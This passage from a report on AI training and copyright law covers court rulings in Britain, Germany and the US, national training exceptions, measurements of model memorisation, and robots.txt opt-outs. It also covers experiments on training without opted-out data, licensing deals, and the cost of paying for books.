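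Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy", namely the model. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in Britain. It did not argue that the weights stored its pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that it could not be one if it had never contained a copy of the work.

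The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had evidence that the model in its case reproduced lyrics, whereas the London judge found that the model in Getty's case did not store the pictures. A British claimant with proof of memorisation might do better than Getty. Neither ruling was final, because the Munich judgment was open to appeal and Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to take its argument about the model to the Court of Appeal.

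Academics also disagree about whether training is reproduction. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a study by Bonadio and Guadamuz with Google funding, argues that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns, though they would welcome more evidence about the technical steps. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may be reproduction. Szpunar thinks that training involves reproduction and that developers therefore need the exception.

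Researchers can measure how much a model memorises. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models whose weights are public, using text from the Books3 collection. They cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They did this by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token, which avoided having to generate the text thousands of times. The test is demanding because a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average to have an even chance of reproducing all 50.

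By that standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while an earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised about 4%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The researchers found that even the largest models did not memorise most books. In a later version of the paper, they used the opening words of the Harry Potter book to make Llama 3.1 70B produce nearly all of it.

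These results suggest that a model can contain copies of some of the works it was trained on, but not all of them. If other courts follow the Munich court, a developer's liability would vary from book to book and would probably be greatest for famous works that appear many times on the web. Developers could reduce this liability by removing duplicate passages before training. A company that has released its model's weights to the public can't filter what other people do with them.

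### Chatbots that fetch the news

Szpunar advised the court to concentrate on grounding. When Gemini fetches a news article to answer a question, he regards this as an online use that the press publishers' right covers. That right protects how an article is written, not the facts it reports, so he would find an infringing reproduction in either of two situations:

- the chatbot gained access to the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall;
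- the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording to such an extent that the reader no longer needs the original.

Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model, or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures against it. According to AFP, Google responded by emphasising Szpunar's view that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information, and by pointing to the controls it offers publishers. If the court follows Szpunar, chatbots could still summarise the news in Europe, but their operators would have to keep the summaries further from the original wording or pay to use it.

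### Other national rules

The table compares eight countries. "By agreement" means that a developer needs a licence unless some general exception happens to apply.

| Country | Rule on commercial training | Opt-out | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Article 30-4 permits copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably prejudice the owner | None in the statute | None | In force since 2019 |
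| Singapore | Section 244 permits copying for computational data analysis, given lawful access | None, and contracts cannot override the exception | None | In force since 2021 |
| Israel | The Justice Ministry considers most training fair use | None | None | Opinion of December 2022, not binding on courts |
| India | No specific exception | None under the proposed compulsory licence | A share of AI revenue, under the proposal | Committee proposal of December 2025 |
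| China | No specific exception; public AI services must use lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property | No statutory scheme | By agreement | Rules on AI services in force since August 2023 |
| Britain | Mining exception covers only non-commercial research | None, since commercial users need permission | By agreement | Government abandoned its opt-out plan in March 2026 |
| Canada | No mining exception; fair dealing covers listed purposes such as research | No statutory scheme | By agreement | Ontario court accepted jurisdiction over news publishers' suit against OpenAI in November 2025 |
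| Australia | No mining exception; fair dealing covers listed purposes | No statutory scheme | By agreement | Government ruled out a mining exception in October 2025; dispute over a new proposal in late 2026 |

Japan's Article 30-4 is less permissive than its reputation suggests, because it has two limits. First, it applies only where the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments a work expresses, which in practice means reading, watching or listening to the work for its content. In 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs suggested that training a model in order to reproduce the expression of particular works falls outside the exception. Second, the use must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. The standard example of such prejudice is copying, without payment, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency thought the same could apply when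 a developer bypasses technical blocks on a site whose owner is preparing such a database. Japanese publishers therefore have a reason to package their archives as databases for AI companies, because developers may then have to pay for material they could otherwise use for free.

Under Singapore's copyright exception, a website can't use its terms of service to forbid analysis. But the developer must have lawful access to the material and generally can't share its copies with others. Israel's Justice Ministry considers AI training generally lawful, but it excluded datasets drawn entirely from one author's work if the developer wants to compete with that author.

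A committee convened by India's industry department recommended taking away copyright owners' right to refuse AI training. Developers could train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for royalties calculated as a percentage of their revenue. A government-appointed panel would set the rate, and a central body would collect the money and distribute it through organisations representing creators. Developers would start paying only when they commercialised their systems. Data would cost more under this scheme, but hardly any of it would become unavailable. India's technology trade body, Nasscom, dissented and wanted an exception for data mining that let owners opt out. The news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI, filed in Delhi in 2024, concerns whether existing law already forbids the training. OpenAI has argued that Indian courts lack jurisdiction because it neither trained its models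 nor keeps its servers in India.

Chinese law restricts AI developers more than OpenAI's warning about China might suggest. China's 2023 rules require developers to use lawful data sources, and the best-known court decisions have held AI services responsible for pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. But those cases concerned what the services produced or hosted, so they do little to restrict pretraining directly.

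In Australia, Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, described growing opposition to a new proposal on AI and copyright.

### Can developers simply train somewhere else?

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally decides whether the copy was lawful. A company can rent computers in Japan, Singapore or the United States and bring only the finished model home. If it can do that cheaply, a strict rule on training in Britain or Australia would move the training abroad without giving local authors much money or keeping their work out of models. Getty's abandoned training claim illustrates the difficulty. Baulard (2026) warns in *Loi Darcos et IA, vers l’exil des data centers* that France's Darcos bill could drive away data centres, and argues for a common European payment system instead.

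The EU has tried to close this gap by regulating sales. Recital 106 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, says that any provider offering a general-purpose model in the EU should follow the Act's copyright rules wherever the training took place. This is meant to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under looser laws. In MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the law scholar João Pedro Quintais says that the recital creates more confusion than clarity, because training abroad is ordinarily governed by that country's copyright law. A recital also can't create a duty that the binding articles don't contain.

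On the reading most favorable to rightsholders, Article 53 requires companies to respect European opt-outs if they want to sell in Europe. The Commission could then fine a company that ignored those opt-outs when training in Texas, even if the copying was lawful there, but a French novelist still might not be able to sue over the copies. Szpunar examined whether EU copyright law can apply to training outside the EU, and IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* reports that he questioned Google about this at the March 2026 hearing. If the judges follow his advice to treat the training questions as hypothetical, their ruling probably won't settle whether it can.

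A country's copyright law can still apply when a model trained abroad is offered there. If a model contains a memorised song, distributing its weights in Germany may mean distributing copies of the song. A developer could avoid this by keeping the weights on foreign servers and offering only a chatbot, but GEMA could still sue over lyrics in the answers German users receive. Foreign developers also can't count on keeping disputes out of local courts. The Ontario judge let the Canadian publishers' case proceed although OpenAI is based in California. A company can therefore choose which country's law governs most of its training copies, but it can't escape Europe's rules on opt-outs and outputs without giving up its European customers.

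## How much training data do refusals, opt-outs and licence fees remove?

Developers lose little when a website refuses AI crawlers if they have plenty of other text, but more once text runs short. The best-known forecast of a shortage, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), projected that the largest models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

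The researchers estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages containing 510 trillion tokens, though the token count could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text was good enough for training. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and the researchers treated this as multiplying the supply by three to five. This gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and at that growth rate datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little under four years.

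The forecast does not subtract text that is off limits because of copyright or an owner's refusal. It also covers only public text by human writers, and the researchers expected developers to find substitutes, such as synthetic data, which is text generated by models. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day. Synthetic data had worked best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and the evidence for ordinary prose was mixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that the leading labs now use synthetic data widely, but it does not test how far synthetic data can extend a dataset.

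Pretraining has not stalled so far. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

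This is evidence against a data shortage that already holds developers back, but it does not show that they found more text. Larger models, more computing power or better training methods could also have lowered the loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would help separate these causes. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, which is a poor guide to the supply of novels or news. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the test sample was small, though he doubted that the acceleration was a measurement error.

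### How much text have websites closed off?

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of training data, audited 14,000 web domains used in the public datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Its paper, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), reported that robots.txt files fully restricted about 1% of the datasets' tokens in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. For the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites in that group had restricted nearly 45% of their tokens.

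These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as restricted if it fully blocked even one of the AI or archiving crawlers in the audit. C4's largest sites fully blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their tokens, Anthropic's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. These rates seem to differ because website owners blocked the crawlers they had heard of.

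Terms of service restrict far more text than robots.txt does. Sites whose terms limited crawling supplied 45% of C4's tokens, but most crawlers don't read terms, and a site's terms often contradicted its robots.txt file.

In a newer count, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and dropped every site whose robots.txt file refused AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The earlier audit had projected a further rise of two to four percentage points by April 2025, so the trend was roughly as projected, although the datasets differ. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

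Opt-outs on this scale would barely change the date when text runs out. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, removing 8% of the stock would bring that date forward by about five weeks, and removing 45% by about eight months. This calculation treats all tokens as equally useful, so it understates the loss if the closed sites have better text than the open ones.

A refusal also doesn't remove copies that already exist. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use, obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but its collection goes back to 2008 and includes pages from many sites that have since opted out. Other websites also republish articles. When Fan and colleagues removed the opted-out sites, the share of documents containing a long passage also found on the New York Times site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

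### Why does robots.txt bind so weakly?

A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, because the website's server will still deliver the page. A password or paywall blocks the crawler unless it bypasses the barrier. American law treats these differently. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated this rule by crawling its sites despite the instructions in their robots.txt files.

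On 15 December 2025, Judge Stein rejected the argument that ignoring robots.txt breaches the DMCA's anti-circumvention provisions. This was the first ruling on the question in AI copyright litigation, according to the case summary *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. He let other claims proceed, including those over infringing outputs and the deliberate removal of copyright information.

The ruling does not make the copying lawful. If training is not fair use, a developer that copied a site has infringed copyright whether or not the site had a robots.txt file. If training is fair use, the file gives the owner little protection under copyright law. It can still help the owner rebut OpenAI's claim of an implied licence. In the EU, by contrast, a valid machine-readable opt-out removes the copyright exception that commercial developers rely on.

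A website owner who wants to keep American crawlers out has to block them technically, sue for breach of the site's terms, or persuade developers to respect the owner's wishes. Blocking works only against crawlers that the site can identify, and it may shut out archives and academic researchers.

### What do models lose without the closed text?

Fan and colleagues tested the effect by training one model on the full FineWeb-Edu dataset and another on the version without opted-out sites, keeping everything else the same. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% and the other averaged 42.8%.

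The second model's small lead comes from a single test, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine, the model trained on everything averaged only about 0.3 points higher. The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6%. They think republished articles and other sources supplied most of the same facts.

Leaving out opted-out sites reduced specialised knowledge more. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and continued its training with medical publishers' pages added back. It scored 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4% after the same extra training without those pages. On a test of health and science facts, it scored 46.9%, compared with 44.5%. Models trained without opted-out sites were also worse at handling facts from tables and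 lists, and at spotting false statements designed to mislead them.

The experiment is better evidence about the effect of changing the mix of text than about the effect of having less of it. Trillions of tokens remained after the filtering, far more than the 100 billion used to train the model. The missing 8% would matter more to a frontier developer trying to use every good page on the web. The largest models may also retain rare facts that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would not retain even if they were in its training data.

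In September 2025, EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a much larger model built under similar rules. One version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers applied recent opt-outs to older web pages too. Respecting robots.txt leaves enough text to train a capable model, but nobody has trained the same model with the excluded pages added to measure the difference.

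A stricter rule would limit developers to text that is out of copyright or carries an open licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court opinions, old books, patents, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They excluded text under licences that prohibit commercial use, and sources they suspected of putting open licences on other people's work.

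Two models with seven billion parameters, one trained on one trillion tokens of open text and the other on two trillion, performed comparably to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. So open text was enough to match a small commercial model from 2023. But at four bytes per token, the collection holds only about two trillion tokens before filtering, roughly an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3. Its books are mostly old, and it has very little recent journalism.

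A model's size may determine whether the quality or the quantity of the closed text matters more. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. A few excellent sources could therefore be worth more to small models than the same number of tokens of ordinary text. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful selection and more from volume. If so, losing a large share of ordinary web pages would do more damage to large models than losing one newspaper.

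### What have developers agreed to pay for?

Most licences are confidential, and many of the prices below come from press reports. The deals also cover different uses.

| Deal | Announced | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros | Training, and summaries of current news in ChatGPT |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Articles in ChatGPT's answers, and improvements to OpenAI's products |
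| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Training, and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | May 2024 | $10 million at first, then further payments | Use of academic books and journals to improve AI systems |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, shared with the author | Training, with limits on verbatim output |
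| Universal Music and Udio | October 2025 | Undisclosed | Training, and generated songs that stay on Udio's platform |
| Warner Music and Suno | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Training of new models, and generated songs with limits on downloads |
| Lionsgate and Runway | September 2024 | Undisclosed | Training of a private model for Lionsgate's own productions |
| Disney and OpenAI | December 2025 | Undisclosed; Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI | Planned video clips with more than 200 characters |

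News companies can keep charging for grounding, because a chatbot needs new articles to answer questions about recent events. It is harder to sell an archive to the same developer twice, since a developer that has trained on it may keep its copy. Grounding therefore gives news publishers a source of income even if Judge Stein rules that training is fair use.

The Universal and Warner deals settled lawsuits, so they reflect the risk of damages as well as the value of the recordings. They also limit what users can do with the songs, which matters to labels that fear generated music will flood streaming services. The developers get training data whose use they would otherwise have to defend in court, but they give up some control of their product.

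Book licences are the easiest to compare with the cost of piracy, because HarperCollins offered a fixed price per title. Each author could choose whether to take part. For web text, the seller is often a platform. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, and the users had no share in the fee.

### What would it cost to pay for every book?

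In July 2026, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with Bartz and other authors. It covers 482,460 books, which works out to $3,109 each. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that copyright owners claimed 440,490 of the books, and that each claimed book would bring in about $3,127 after legal fees and costs, often split equally between author and publisher. Several appeals followed. Two concern lawyers' fees, and a class member has also challenged the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

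Judge Alsup had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it bought and scanned. If a second-hand copy costs $15, including scanning, the same 482,460 books would have cost about $7.2 million, less than a two-hundredth of the settlement. The next table extends these prices to ten trillion words, assuming 100,000 words a book.

| Basis | Price per book | 482,460 books | Ten trillion words |
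|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning | $15 | $7.2 million | $1.5 billion |
| Bartz settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion | $311 billion |
| HarperCollins licence for three years | $5,000 | $2.4 billion | $500 billion |

The last column is hypothetical, because it would require 100 million books, and Google estimated in 2010 that only about 130 million existed in all languages. Most of a developer's text has to come from the web, where few owners could charge three cents a word.

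The settlement also isn't a licence price. According to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), it releases only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over outputs and the company's later conduct. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, whereas a licensee would expect to keep and use the text. The company has told the court that it did not use those files to train any commercially released model.

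The amount paid per book reflects the law of damages more than the book's usefulness for training. The judge compared it with the statutory minimum of $750, which it exceeds about fourfold, and with the risk that the authors might win nothing at trial. The payment is the same for a famous novel and an obscure manual, and there is none for unregistered books, though a model could learn just as much from them.

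A start-up with venture funding could afford $7.2 million for half a million books, though many university laboratories could not. Only a few companies could pay $1.5 billion, and Anthropic is doing so in instalments until September 2027. Ten trillion words would cost $311 billion, more than twice the 2025 profit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. No developer would pay that, so a fee at that level would effectively ban training on most of the text. Developers would turn to open, synthetic and selectively licensed data instead, and the largest companies would have an advantage because they could afford the most licences.
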